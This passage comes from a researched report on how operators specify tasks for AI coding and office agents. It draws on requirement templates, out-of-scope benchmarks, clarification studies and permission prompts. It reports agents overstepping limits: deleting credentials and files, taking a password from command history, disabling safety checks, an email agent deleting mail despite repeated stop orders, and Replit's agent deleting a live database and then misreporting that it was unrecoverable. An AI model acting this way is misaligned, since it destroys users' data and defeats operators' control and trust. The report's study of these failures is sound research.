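The patterns cover several conditions that people handle badly on their own. "When" and "while" distinguish events from states, which people writing home automation rules often confuse. "Where" limits a requirement to certain versions of a product, a restriction that was missing from the Bosch fan requirement. "If" and "then" introduce exceptions, which none of Miller's students wrote down.

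But a writer can't learn from EARS which exceptions exist. "The agent shall cancel every booking unpaid after 1 September" fits the first pattern, but an agent following it would still cancel the speakers' rooms. Other templates cover more. Volere, for example, has fields for the reason behind a requirement and for how to tell whether the system meets it. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (Peng et al., 2025) counts Volere among the widely adopted templates.

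Großer, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking requirement template systems*, compared free text with five template systems (sets of sentence patterns), including EARS. They started from 249 free-text requirements for five projects (described in a related paper by Großer, Rukavitsyna and Jürjens). Four of the five systems improved all seven measures of quality. However, after a test with 43 people, mostly students, the researchers concluded that templates take substantial training to use. For example, EARS gives "if" and "when" different uses, but most people use them interchangeably.

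Templates are also less well tested than their long history suggests. *Controlled Natural Language for Requirements Specification* (Darif, El Boussaidi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 133 studies of templates and similar restricted forms of language. EARS is established in many companies, but only 21 of the studies reported any industrial use, and most approaches had no validation beyond worked examples. In 83% of the studies, the approach did not restrict which words people could put in the blanks. Such a template would accept "Target: stale bookings", even though "stale" is ambiguous.

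### Suggestions beside the sentence

A template helps more if it appears when the writer needs it. *Identifying the Implied*, by Riaz, King and colleagues, tested this in four experiments with 205 participants in university classes in the United States, Italy and Costa Rica. They read descriptions of healthcare or mobile banking software and looked for security requirements that the text implied but didn't state. For instance, a statement that staff can view a patient's discharge instructions implies that the system should hide the instructions from everyone else and record who has looked at them.

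For each sentence of the description, 111 people saw suggested templates with blanks to fill in. They found 46% of the implied requirements on average, compared with 25% for the 94 people who had no templates. The second group had an example of a finished requirement for every template, so the gain probably came less from having the information than from seeing the relevant part of it as they read each sentence.

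The comparison somewhat favored the templates, because the researchers wrote the answer key from the same templates and participants could score by accepting suggestions without thinking. To check for unthinking acceptance, two of the experiments included irrelevant suggestions. In the larger experiment, 26 of 55 participants accepted at least one, and in the smaller, all nine did, accepting an average of eight each. Most people seem to have used some judgment, but few used it perfectly, and even with templates they missed more than half of the requirements.

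In the first two experiments, only about 60% of the people with templates filled in the blanks. The rate rose to 78% and then 100% in later experiments, when the researchers pointed out which words in each sentence named the person, the action and the data. Participants in the later experiments also had more to gain from good work, so the researchers ran a small follow-up in which people got the same help but the exercise didn't count toward a grade, and 15 of 18 filled in the blanks. Software that has already found the relevant names can therefore make a template more useful by offering them to the operator.

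### Removing a scope statement

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured what agents did with and without a written limit, whereas the experiments above measured what people wrote. Its benchmark, OverEager-Bench (May 2026), consists of harmless requests, such as tidying a folder or deploying a program, that an agent can complete without overstepping. Each scenario contains traps, such as a valuable file that looks like clutter. A program checks the record of each run and counts an action as out of scope if it was unauthorized and either changed the system or read sensitive data.

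The researchers tried scripted cautious, moderate and reckless behavior on each scenario. To make sure the scenarios could distinguish careful agents from careless ones, they kept only those in which reckless behavior set off more traps than cautious behavior did.

A separate test of scope statements used 76 hand-picked scenarios. Each scenario had two versions of the prompt, identical except that one included a block stating the scope of the user's consent. Three models ran both versions in Claude Code. Removing the statement raised the share of scenarios with out-of-scope actions from 0% to 17.1% for GLM-4.6, from 3.9% to 21.1% for MiniMax-M2.7, and from 3.9% to 15.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. All three increases were statistically significant.

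Operators will probably see a smaller benefit than these differences suggest. Qu and colleagues describe the differences as an upper bound because the hand-picked scenarios were especially sensitive to the statement. The results were also unstable. Without the statement, MiniMax-M2.7 went out of scope in 21.1% of scenarios in the first test, but in only 6.6% when the researchers repeated it with a different random seed.

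The main benchmark suggests a smaller benefit. Its 500 scenarios varied in wording, files and traps, as real requests do. About a third of the prompts explicitly stated what was out of scope, a third came with a hint in a project file, and a third had neither. GLM-4.6 went out of scope in 11.8% of the scenarios with an explicit statement and 14.4% of those with neither. For MiniMax-M2.7, the figures were 10.1% and 13.2%. Neither difference was statistically significant, but with only about 167 scenarios per group, the results are compatible with anything from no benefit to a reduction of around ten percentage points.

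Qu and colleagues also argue that when the prompt spells out the scope, the agent stops working out boundaries for itself and merely matches its actions to the declared text. A benchmark that included scope statements in every prompt would make agents look safer than they are.

The reason a limit works matters, because an agent that only matches text might obey "leave .env alone" and still delete a backup called .env.old. The experiment doesn't show whether agents only match text, since even an agent that understood limits perfectly would make fewer mistakes after being told what they were. A better test would use statements that clearly imply a limit without naming the file it protects.

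### The same model in four harnesses

The full benchmark covered 15 pairings of harness and model in about 7,500 runs. Three of the models ran in all four harnesses. The table gives their rates of out-of-scope actions, along with rates for Sonnet 4.6 from *SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by many of the same researchers.

| Harness | Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 | Sonnet 4.6 in the follow-up |
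|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% | 19.6% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% | 11.2% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% | 11.0% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% | 42.8% |

In OverEager-Bench, Sonnet 4.6 was about 25 times as likely to go out of scope in Claude Code as in OpenHands. Qu and colleagues attribute the difference to how much each harness allows. They class OpenHands as a harness that asks whether to continue and the other three as permissive. Out-of-scope rates were 0.2% to 4.5% in OpenHands and 5.4% to 27.7% in the others. Agents in OpenHands also completed 74.8% of their tasks, slightly more than in any other harness, so doing less doesn't explain their lower rates.

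However, the researchers switched off interactive confirmation in all four harnesses for these runs, so it is less clear that asking explains the gap. The follow-up also reversed the ranking. Across five models, agents in OpenHands went out of scope in 36.2% of runs on average, compared with 11.2% to 16.1% in the other harnesses.

Unlike the first study, the follow-up put extra pressure on agents to overstep, gave more runs to the kinds of scenario that most often led them to do so, and counted any file they added or deleted without being asked. Both studies suggest that the harness matters a lot, but neither gives an operator good grounds for choosing one harness over another.

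The percentages in OverEager-Bench may also be somewhat too high. When people rechecked 50 of its runs, they agreed with 19 of the 25 violations the program had flagged and found none it had missed.

### One folder, five files

The cleanup scenario shows what a scope statement has to do. A user casually asks an agent to tidy up a folder that holds two project files (README.md and notes.txt), two pieces of trash (scratch.tmp and .DS_Store) and a file called .env.old. Programmers often keep passwords in files named .env, and this old backup contains the only copy of a database address and an access key for a live system.

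In Qu and colleagues' illustration, a careful agent deletes the trash and asks about anything else. Agents in three of the four harnesses destroyed the credentials, and Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 deleted all five files. A test that checked only whether the trash was gone would have passed the agents that destroyed the credentials.

Suppose the operator rewrites the request with a six-field template but has forgotten what .env.old contains.

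| Field | What the operator writes | Does it protect the credentials? |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Clear the trash out of this folder. | No. An old backup can look like trash. |
| Exact target | scratch.tmp and .DS_Store, nothing else | Yes. The backup isn't on the list. |
| Permitted actions | List the folder's contents and delete files. | No. The agent may delete files. |
| Forbidden actions | Don't delete README.md or notes.txt. | No. The operator didn't think of the backup. |
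| When to ask | Ask before deleting anything that has no other copy. | Probably, if the agent checks for copies. |
| How to check completion | The two target files are gone and the other three remain. | No. It reveals the loss afterwards. |

Filling in the field for the exact target prevents the deletion, and the operator can do so without knowing about the credentials. UnderSpecBench found that agents are poor at guessing targets, so this field would be worth having anyway. The list of forbidden actions protects only what the operator remembers to include, and an operator who remembers the credentials has little need for the template. Such a list could also do harm, because naming two protected files might imply that the agent may delete the rest.

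The operator has to look in the folder before naming the target, which takes seconds with five files but is impractical with five thousand. With that many, the operator could give a rule, such as "only files ending in .tmp", or ask the agent for a list before it deletes anything. Nobody has tested this particular rewrite, and agents sometimes cross limits that a prompt states clearly.

Naming the target doesn't always help. In another scenario, a user clearly names the target by asking the agent to deploy the current service to a staging system, where developers try out software before release. Claude Code with GLM-4.6 searched the user's command history for a database password, copied it into a configuration file and successfully deployed the service. Here the field for permitted actions matters most. An entry could be "use only the credentials in the deployment settings", with an instruction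 to ask the user if a credential is missing.

### Files that apply to every task

Few operators will fill in six fields for every small job. Programmers often write their recurring instructions once, in a file that the harness gives to the agent at the start of each session, usually with a name like AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. *Agent READMEs* (2025) describes these files as a persistent memory that saves developers from explaining the same rules in every session. One example, from a bioinformatics project, has just 21 lines about running commands, code style and folder layout.

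More than 60,000 public projects contain an instruction file for coding agents, and AI companies recommend them, but these files don't seem to make agents much better at programming. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding agents on 300 tasks from an established benchmark and 138 from lesser-known projects whose developers had written instruction files. The agents worked with no file, with an AI-generated one or, for the 138 tasks, with the developers' own.

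The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4 points on average. Generated files lowered it by 0.5 points on the first set of tasks and 2 points on the second. None of these changes was statistically significant. *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation* (2026) says the experiment showed that such files generally reduce success, which overstates the results. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) reports another experiment, which found no improvement in correctness on three Python projects but couldn't rule out gains smaller than 10 to 15 points.

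The files had a much clearer effect on cost. In Gloaguen and colleagues' experiment, generated files raised the average cost of a task by 20% to 23%, and the developers' files raised it by up to 19%. The agents followed the instructions, which led them to run more tests and read more files. For example, they used a tool called uv 1.6 times per task on average when a file mentioned it, and almost never otherwise. Most of the files also included a project overview, but this didn't help agents find the relevant code sooner.

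These results are weak evidence about whether standing files prevent intent mismatches. The tests checked only the agents' code, not what else the agents did. For the 138 newer tasks, the researchers also had a model rewrite the descriptions, because many of the originals were too vague to test. This made the experiment a fairer measure of programming ability, but it removed some of the gaps that a standing file might have filled.

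A standing file is most likely to help with facts that apply to many tasks and that the agent can't find elsewhere. Gloaguen and colleagues similarly advise developers to include only what the project's other documents don't cover. For the conference, one line saying that speakers pay after the event could prevent the same mistake every time someone asks about unpaid bookings. But the file needs to be kept up to date, because if next year's speakers pay in advance, the old line could make the agent keep rooms it should release.

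### A specification before the code

Some programming tools have the agent draft the specification, including GitHub's open-source toolkit Spec Kit and Amazon's Kiro, both introduced in 2025. The operator describes in a few sentences what the software should do. The agent turns this into a list of requirements, then a technical plan and a list of tasks, and the operator can correct each document before the agent writes any code. Kiro's requirements follow the EARS patterns. Spec Kit's template includes an instruction for the agent to mark unclear points instead of guessing.

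This way of working suits people who find it easier to recognize a requirement than to think of one. The main risk is that they accept too much, like the people who accepted irrelevant templates in Riaz and colleagues' experiments. A long and tidy draft may also look complete when requirements are missing.

The documents mostly describe the software to build, so limits on the agent's behavior need a separate place. A detailed specification for a login page might not include a rule against the agent searching the user's command history for passwords. Reviewing several documents also takes time, which is easier to justify for a new feature than for tidying a folder.

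### How long a template should be

Each added rule is another that the agent can break. Suppose an agent follows each rule 99% of the time and its lapses are independent. It will follow every rule about 95% of the time if there are five rules, but only about 67% of the time if there are forty.

Models can also follow each rule less reliably as the list grows. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (2025), Jaroslawicz and colleagues asked models to write a business report using every keyword on a list. When the list had 500 keywords, the best model included 68% of them. Newer models probably do better, and few operators write close to 500 rules, but including a keyword is also simpler than respecting a limit throughout a long task. Gloaguen and colleagues found that the length of an instruction file made no significant difference to success. The developers' files ranged from 24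 to 2,003 words, but the researchers didn't measure how reliably agents followed each rule in the longer ones.

People tire of long templates too. In *An Industry-Driven Template for the Documentation of Non-Functional Requirements*, Molenaar and Dalpiaz asked three practitioners at a large Dutch organization to try two templates for requirements such as speed and availability. One was fairly open, while the other provided a sentence with blanks for each type of requirement. The practitioners found the second more specific but saw a "risk of filling it in for the sake of filling it in". They also thought colleagues would be less likely to read the templates if each type had its own.

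In later interviews, practitioners tried the researchers' own template. They most valued the field for a measurable test of whether the system meets the requirement. The equivalent in an instruction to an agent is the field for how to check that the task is complete. An operator who can't fill in that field may not have decided what the result should be.

A short template can cover a lot. Molenaar and Dalpiaz cite a 2018 study in which Kopczyńska and colleagues examined 40 projects that could draw on a catalog of 400 templates. About a fifth of the templates accounted for almost 80% of the requirements, and the average project used less than a tenth of the catalog. Out-of-scope actions are similarly concentrated. Four of the 24 kinds in OverEager-Bench accounted for 62% of the most severe violations: deleting too much during a cleanup, disabling a safety check, exposing personal data and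 changing configuration without permission.

A template for coding agents could have a line for each of these four and more general fields for the rest. For example, a field for files that exist in only one copy could cover .env.old, which is too specific to have its own line.

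## Interfaces that ask before they act

With a template, the operator answers the same questions every time, before anyone has looked at the files or the bookings. An agent can look first, and if it finds that 12 of the 47 unpaid bookings belong to speakers, it can ask only about those 12. To do so, it has to notice the gap in its instructions, judge whether it matters, word a question, get an answer and act on it.

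Any of these steps can fail. The agent may see nothing odd about the 47 unpaid bookings, or it may notice the speakers and assume they don't matter. It may ask "Shall I go ahead with the cancellations?" without mentioning the speakers. The organizer may be on a plane and unreachable, or may type "yes" without reading the question. Even after getting a clear answer, the agent may cancel the speakers' rooms because it is still working from its old list.

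### When a question is worth its cost

Researchers were working on the second step, judging whether a gap matters, long before language models. In 1999, Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, described a Microsoft program called LookOut. (In a mixed-initiative interface, either the person or the software can take the next step.) LookOut read each email as its user opened it and estimated the probability p that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It could then do nothing, ask, or open the calendar and fill in the appointment. The expected value of acting is an average over the two possibilities:

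$$EU(\text{act}) = p\,u(\text{act, wanted}) + (1-p)\,u(\text{act, unwanted})$$

Here u is the value of each outcome to the user. Asking and doing nothing have formulas of the same form, and the program picks the option whose formula gives the highest value. Usually that means doing nothing when p is low, acting when p is high, and asking in between. The thresholds depend on the circumstances. If the user is concentrating on something else, an unwanted calendar window does more harm, so LookOut should be more certain the user wants one before opening it.

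An agent with a task to do can seldom choose to do nothing, so its choice is between acting on its best guess and asking. The test is the same as for deciding whether a requirement is worth writing down, with the cost of asking in place of the effort of writing. Let w be the chance that the guess is wrong, L the cost of that error and c the cost of asking. If an answer would settle the matter, the agent should ask when

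$$wL > c$$

Suppose the agent's guess has a 30% chance of being wrong and a question takes two minutes of the operator's time. If an error would waste 200 minutes, the expected loss is 60 minutes, so the agent should ask. If it would waste one minute, the expected loss is 0.3 minutes, so the agent should go ahead.

The rule works only if the agent's estimates are roughly right. If the true chance of a 200-minute error is 30% but the agent estimates 0.5%, it calculates an expected loss of one minute and goes ahead. This saves the two minutes that asking would take but loses 60 on average. Overconfidence has to be extreme to do damage here, because an agent that estimated 5% would calculate an expected loss of ten minutes and ask. If the error would waste only 20 minutes, an agent that estimated 5% would calculate an expected loss of one minute and not ask, although the true expected loss is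 six. Ordinary overconfidence therefore does damage mainly when errors would waste a moderate amount of time, and such errors are probably common in office work.

Underestimating the harm an error would do has the same effect, and may explain why the agents in UnderSpecBench were hardly more cautious with live systems.

Horvitz also describes how software can handle uncertainty by doing less, but doing it correctly. When LookOut couldn't determine which day an email meant, it opened the calendar at the right week and left the rest to the user. The hotel agent could likewise prepare the list of cancellations without carrying them out.

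### Noticing the gap

An agent can't weigh whether to ask about a gap it hasn't noticed. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents can tell a complete instruction from an incomplete one. The study started with 500 real bug reports, all detailed enough for a programmer to work from. GPT-4o wrote a shorter version of each that left out details such as error messages and code. Agents received one version or the other and could ask questions, so a good agent would ask about the short reports and start on the full ones without asking.

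Claude Sonnet 4 did best. When the prompt said only that the model could ask if anything was unclear, it failed to ask questions on 44% of the short reports and asked unnecessary ones on 8% of the full reports. When the prompt said that asking was critical to success, those rates fell to 18% and 3%. An operator can make this improvement by adding one sentence to the prompt.

Encouraging a model to ask questions doesn't always work, though. Qwen 3 Coder, which is about as good at programming, never asked any, however strongly the prompt encouraged it. DeepSeek-V2 asked less as the encouragement grew. With moderate encouragement, Llama 3.1 70B asked questions about most of the short reports, but also about 95% of the full ones. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may respond differently. The test also counted only questions in the first three turns, which penalizes an agent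 that explores the code first.

Agents do ask for clarification in everyday use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers 500,000 Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. According to a secondhand account from Cosmic, a software vendor, Claude Code asked questions in 16.4% of turns on the most complex tasks, and people interrupted it in 7.1%.

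Claude Code stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). It also stopped to clarify vague or incomplete requests (13%), ask for missing passwords or access (12%), and get approval (11%). When people interrupted, their most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%). Some of those interruptions must have filled gaps that the agent hadn't asked about. Anthropic used Claude to sort the reasons. The company cautions that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

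### How much the answers restore

LHAW, the February 2026 benchmark that removes information from long tasks, provides the most complete evidence of how much asking questions helps. Pu and colleagues made 285 altered tasks from three existing benchmarks by deleting one or two pieces of information from each instruction. Each agent attempted every altered task three times without a way to ask questions, then three times with a tool for questioning a simulated user. The table shows results for the 100 tasks that require an agent to combine several online tools. A task counts as a success if at least one of the three runs succeeded.

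| Model | Complete instruction | Information removed | Information removed, agent can ask | Runs with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 46% | 72% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% |

Asking questions recovered between 43% and 67% of the success lost to missing information. The three scores of 100% occur because Pu and colleagues kept only tasks that those three models had solved at least once. Counting the best of three runs also inflates the scores in every column, because an operator usually gets one run.

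The gains depended heavily on the kind of work. On tasks in a simulated software company, where agents often failed even with complete instructions, being able to ask added only four to seven points. On code repair, GPT-5.2 rose from 69% to 91%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 79% and asked in only 11% of its runs. One likely explanation is that a good programmer can read the code to work out much of what a bug report omits, so Sonnet 4.5 had less need to ask.

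In Ambig-SWE, Vijayvargiya and colleagues also tested a prompt that required models to ask questions. With it, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with full reports, compared with 54% for Llama 3.1. How a model used the answers mattered as much as how many it got. Qwen 3 Coder sometimes asked which files needed changing, received the answer, and then searched the code for them anyway. It solved 52% of the faults when it had been told the files and 55% when it had not.

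Asking also didn't save work. Claude Sonnet 4 took an average of 75 steps when it asked and 65 when it couldn't. This suggests that, at least for these models, questions don't shorten the task enough to make up for the steps they add, although asking is still worthwhile if the result is right.

### Too many questions, too few, or several at once

On the online-tool tasks, GPT-5.2 asked questions in almost every run and tied with Sonnet 4.5 for the largest improvement. But it asked in more runs than Sonnet 4.5 did, and asked more questions per run, so each question brought less than half as much improvement. Pu and colleagues used a model to look for faults in the questions, and it judged that GPT-5.2 asked more than it needed to in 38% of its runs with questions, while Gemini 3 Flash asked too little in 31%. Across all models, it found too little asking in 26% of runs with questions, but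 in 48% of those that failed.

The most common fault was bundling several questions into one. Whether bundling does harm depends on who is answering. A simulated user can answer three questions as easily as one. A person may prefer one interruption to three, but may also answer only part of the message. In an example from *Curiosity by Design* (Darji and Lutellier, 2025), a coding assistant asks what data a function should return and what should happen if the request for the data fails. The user answers only the first question, and the assistant decides for itself how to handle the failure.

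What an agent asks about matters too. In Ambig-SWE, Llama 3.1 asked questions like "Are there any existing workarounds?", which yielded little information. DeepSeek-V2 asked about details of the code that the person reporting the bug often wouldn't know. The Claude Sonnet models read the code first and then asked about the behavior the user wanted. Claude Sonnet 4 learned nearly as much as Qwen 3 Coder while asking four questions per task instead of six.

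Operators can also influence how readily an agent asks questions by telling it how available the user is. Pu and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 different descriptions of the same user. When the prompt described someone sitting beside the agent and waiting to help, the model asked 266 questions in 300 runs. When it described a busy executive to be interrupted only to avoid a factual failure, the model asked 124. Compared with runs in which the model could not ask, the share of checks its work passed was 25.6 percentage points higher with the patient user and 16.7 points higher with the executive.

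The patient user answered 142 more questions than the executive, or about half a question per run. At two minutes each, that is roughly one extra minute per run for 8.9 more points. By the decision rule, the extra questions are worth it if a completely failed task would waste more than about 11 minutes of the operator's time, which seems likely for most work that people delegate. For trivial tasks, the executive's setting is better.

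### Training agents to choose their questions

Developers can also train a model to ask useful questions. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small model that works alongside an agent. After each tool call, the small model either asks the user something or stays silent. During training it earns a reward according to how much the answer tells it about what the user wants:

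$$R = \frac{1}{L}\left[\log P(G \mid x, Q, A) - \log P(G \mid x)\right]$$

In this formula, G is a written statement of the user's true goal, L is its length in tokens, x is the conversation so far, and Q and A are the question and the answer. P is the probability that the model gives to the goal. Suppose the model gives a probability of 10% to "cancel the unpaid bookings except the speakers'", and an answer about speakers raises this to 80%. Ignoring the division by length, the reward is the logarithm of 8, about 2.1. Asking which font to use for the list leaves the probability at 10%, so the reward is zero. The reward may even be negative if the answer is a distraction, whereas asking nothing always gives a reward of zero.

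Deng and colleagues tested the model on simulated customer service for a shop and an airline, with five different agents. Average success rose from 23.6% to 27.3%, and the model asked about 1.2 questions per task. A larger model without this training asked twice as many questions, but success was slightly lower than with no questions. In a separate test, Deng and colleagues let the trained model ask more and more questions. Success rose at first, then leveled off or fell, apparently because the extra conversation distracted the agent.

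They also trained a version using another model's ratings of its questions as the reward. With that version, one agent's success rate fell from 15.4% to 13.2%, so highly rated questions can still fail to help an agent or even make it do worse. The same agent reached 17.8% with the information-gain model and 18% when it had the user's complete goal from the start. A few good questions therefore provided nearly all of the possible benefit. But the benefit was small, and the agent still failed 82% of the tasks even with the complete goal.

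Information gain measures only how much an answer reduces uncertainty about the goal. An answer about a table's layout scores the same as one about deleting a customer's records if both make the goal equally clearer. An agent trained this way would still need an estimate of how much harm each error would do. The training also requires a known true goal for every example, which developers have for simulated customers but seldom for real ones.

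Answers can even make a model's guess worse. In *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (November 2026), Sikes and Sreedharan tested whether models could work out goals that a person hadn't stated. In each of 500 planning puzzles, such as stacking blocks or delivering packages, a robot knew only some of the person's goals, and the person was mistaken about the starting conditions. A model saw the plan the person had in mind and had to name every goal. No model asked a question unprompted, but this proves little, because the prompt told the models to name the goals and gave them no one to ask.

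When the researchers told the models to ask questions and had another model answer, the results were mixed. Gemma 4 26B named exactly the right goals in 42% of the block puzzles, up from 13%. On puzzles about planetary rovers, Qwen3.5 27B fell from 52% to 37%. Some answers contained false statements, such as that an incomplete list of goals was complete. After reading the answers, Qwen3.5 also added goals that nobody had in 36% of its responses, up from 11%. An invented goal could lead an agent to act outside the scope of its task. Both models are fairly small, and stronger ones might be better at discounting a bad answer.

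### When a person has to answer

In all these experiments, a model played the user. Vijayvargiya and colleagues' simulated user was given the full report and told which files needed changing. Pu and colleagues' simulated user had the deleted text. Deng and colleagues' simulated user gave information only in reply to specific questions, because otherwise the model they were training would have learned to collect rewards for vague ones. None of these simulated users had to remember anything or decide what they wanted, and they were always available to answer. Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated user may be more cooperative than real people.

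A real operator may not know the answer to an agent's question. If the agent asks what to do about a guest who has paid half, the organizer may need to consult the treasurer. The question is still useful because it brings up a decision that someone has to make, but answering it will take more than two minutes.

An operator may also answer carelessly. If only a share s of answers settle the matter, the rule becomes

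$$s\,wL > c$$

With a 30% chance of error and a loss of 10 minutes, the expected loss is three minutes, so a two-minute question is worth asking. If only half of the answers help, the question saves an average of a minute and a half, which is less than it takes to ask. For the 200-minute error, the question is still well worth asking. This calculation assumes that a bad answer leaves things as they were, but it may make them worse, because the agent now has what looks like permission for the wrong action.

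The operator may also be away. An agent that finds a gap in its instructions at seven in the evening and waits for an answer may lose 14 hours. It could instead read the booking records early and ask before the organizer leaves, or carry on with the parts of the task that don't depend on the answer. LookOut had a modest version of this problem. People wanted time to read an email before the program offered to help with it, and more time for longer emails, so Horvitz made the program wait longer when the email was longer.

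Studies with human participants have measured outcomes other than an agent's actions. The best controlled, *PromptPilot* (Gutheil, Müller and colleagues, 2025), randomly assigned 80 people to write prompts with or without an assistant. The prompts were for three texts: a social media thread about a new market research tool, a profile of a typical customer for an eco-friendly care product, and a blog post in the form of a short story. The assistant asked about what was missing from the prompt and then suggested a new version, which the person could edit before sending. GPT-4o scored the finished texts out of 100.

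The median score was 78.3 with the assistant and 61.7 without it, a moderate and statistically significant difference (p = 0.045 after correcting for multiple tests). When the tasks were analyzed separately, only the social media task showed a significant improvement. The assistant both asked questions and rewrote the prompt, so the experiment can't show which of these helped.

The setup also made questions look more useful than they would be in normal work. Participants could send only one prompt per task, whereas people using a chatbot can usually see a poor result and try again. The task description on their screen also answered every question. A single attempt is realistic for an agent that acts immediately and can't undo its actions, but having every answer at hand is unrealistic even then.

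Darji and Lutellier showed undergraduates with programming experience questions from their assistant and from the same small model before training. The students found the trained model's questions more precise in 68% of cases and usually preferred the code it wrote after getting an answer. But they were judging prepared examples rather than working on their own projects, so the study measured which questions people like.

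### Approving an action and answering a question

Questions compete for attention with permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users approve 93% of these prompts and warns that constant prompts lead to "approval fatigue". Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a newer figure of 97%.

Anthropic commissioned an experiment to test how well people review the prompts. In it, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks with Claude Code, and one permission prompt in each session showed an obviously dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

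Fatigue is only part of the problem, because most people missed the danger even when fresh. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also used the result to justify replacing most permission prompts with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Even so, a real developer would have to be several times as vigilant as these testers for manual approval to be a dependable safeguard.

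Approving an action is a different task from answering a question about intent. To judge a permission prompt, the operator has to work out what the command will do and whether that matches what they want. Approving is nearly always right, and it is also the quickest way to continue the work. To answer a question about intent, the operator supplies information that the agent lacks. An organizer can answer "Cancel booking 4471?" by reflex, without noticing that the booking belongs to an unpaid speaker. "Should unpaid speakers keep their rooms or lose them?" gives the organizer that fact and requires a decision.

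Some of Anthropic's data fits this explanation. Users reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before it starts. A plan describes in words what the agent intends to do, so users can compare it with what they want. But a plan also contains more to disagree with than a single command, and users may reject one just to ask for a small change. The higher rejection rate therefore doesn't show that people catch more serious mistakes in plans.

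Rewording an approval prompt isn't enough to make it a useful question. An organizer who has just clicked through 50 permission prompts may well answer "Twelve of these belong to speakers. Cancel them too?" with a reflexive "yes". That would be harder to do if the interface offered two named options, with neither marked as the default, and if questions about intent looked different from permission prompts. These suggestions follow from the data but haven't been tested.

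Handing routine approvals to an automatic check could leave the operator with more attention for the agent's questions, but the check can't replace those questions. Anthropic designed its check to block actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. Cancelling a booking may not appear to be any of these when the organizer has asked for cancellations. AM-Bench's estimates suggest that agents' questions also rarely fix a missing constraint, because agents seldom ask about one. The speakers would keep their rooms only if the agent noticed who they were and asked about them, and the organizer read the question.

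## When agents break instructions that were clear

An agent may cancel rooms even though the organizer asked to see the list first. Such cases are the strongest objection to training operators to write better specifications, because if agents often break clear instructions, people could learn to write perfect ones and still find the wrong rooms cancelled.

How serious the objection is depends on why agents break clear instructions. The harness may have removed the instruction from the model's context. Something in the task or its surroundings may push the agent toward a forbidden step. Training may have given the model goals that compete with the instruction, such as passing tests by any means. Or the agent may try to comply but lack the skill. These causes are hard to tell apart in real incidents.

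### An inbox and a database

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety and alignment at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete. She added, "don't action until I tell you to." The agent began deleting email anyway. Yue told it to stop three times within minutes from her phone, but it kept going, and she had to run to the computer it was working on. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced her posts on his blog. According to Fortune (2026), the same arrangement had worked for weeks in a test inbox. Yue explained that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the harness replaces a long conversation with a summary, and that her instruction got lost.

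Compaction could explain why the deletions began, but not why they continued. Either the harness didn't pass her messages to the model while it was working, or the model received clear orders to stop and ignored them, and her posts don't show which.

In the other incident, in July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software entrepreneurs, was trying out Replit's coding agent. He had told it not to change any code without permission, according to his account in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). The agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Fortune (2025) reports that this happened during a "code and action freeze", which should have ruled out any such change. The agent then told Lemkin he couldn't restore the data, but he was able to.

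Both agents admitted breaking their instructions. Lemkin's agent wrote that it had panicked when its queries returned nothing, and Yue's wrote "I violated it", as IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reports. These statements reveal little about why the agents did so, because a model can write a plausible explanation of an action without knowing what led to it.

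Replit's chief executive said the deletion "should never be possible" and announced changes to the software, including automatic separation of test and live databases. A course in writing instructions would have done little for Lemkin, because his prohibition was already clear. It might have taught him to doubt the agent's claim that the data was gone, and he told Fortune he would now challenge that claim.

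### Rules that a summary leaves out

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When a session approaches the limit, the harness usually has a model write a summary and continues from it. The model then sees an operator's rule only if the summary repeats it or the harness supplies it again.

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recreated Yue's case with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from 2025. In 100 sessions, the agent reviewed an inbox under the rule "don't act until I tell you to." Before compaction, it deleted nothing. After compaction, the researchers sent a message such as "continue", and in 30 sessions the agent deleted email without approval. This happened in 28 of the 75 sessions where the compaction summary had lost the rule, but in only two of the 25 where the summary had kept it.

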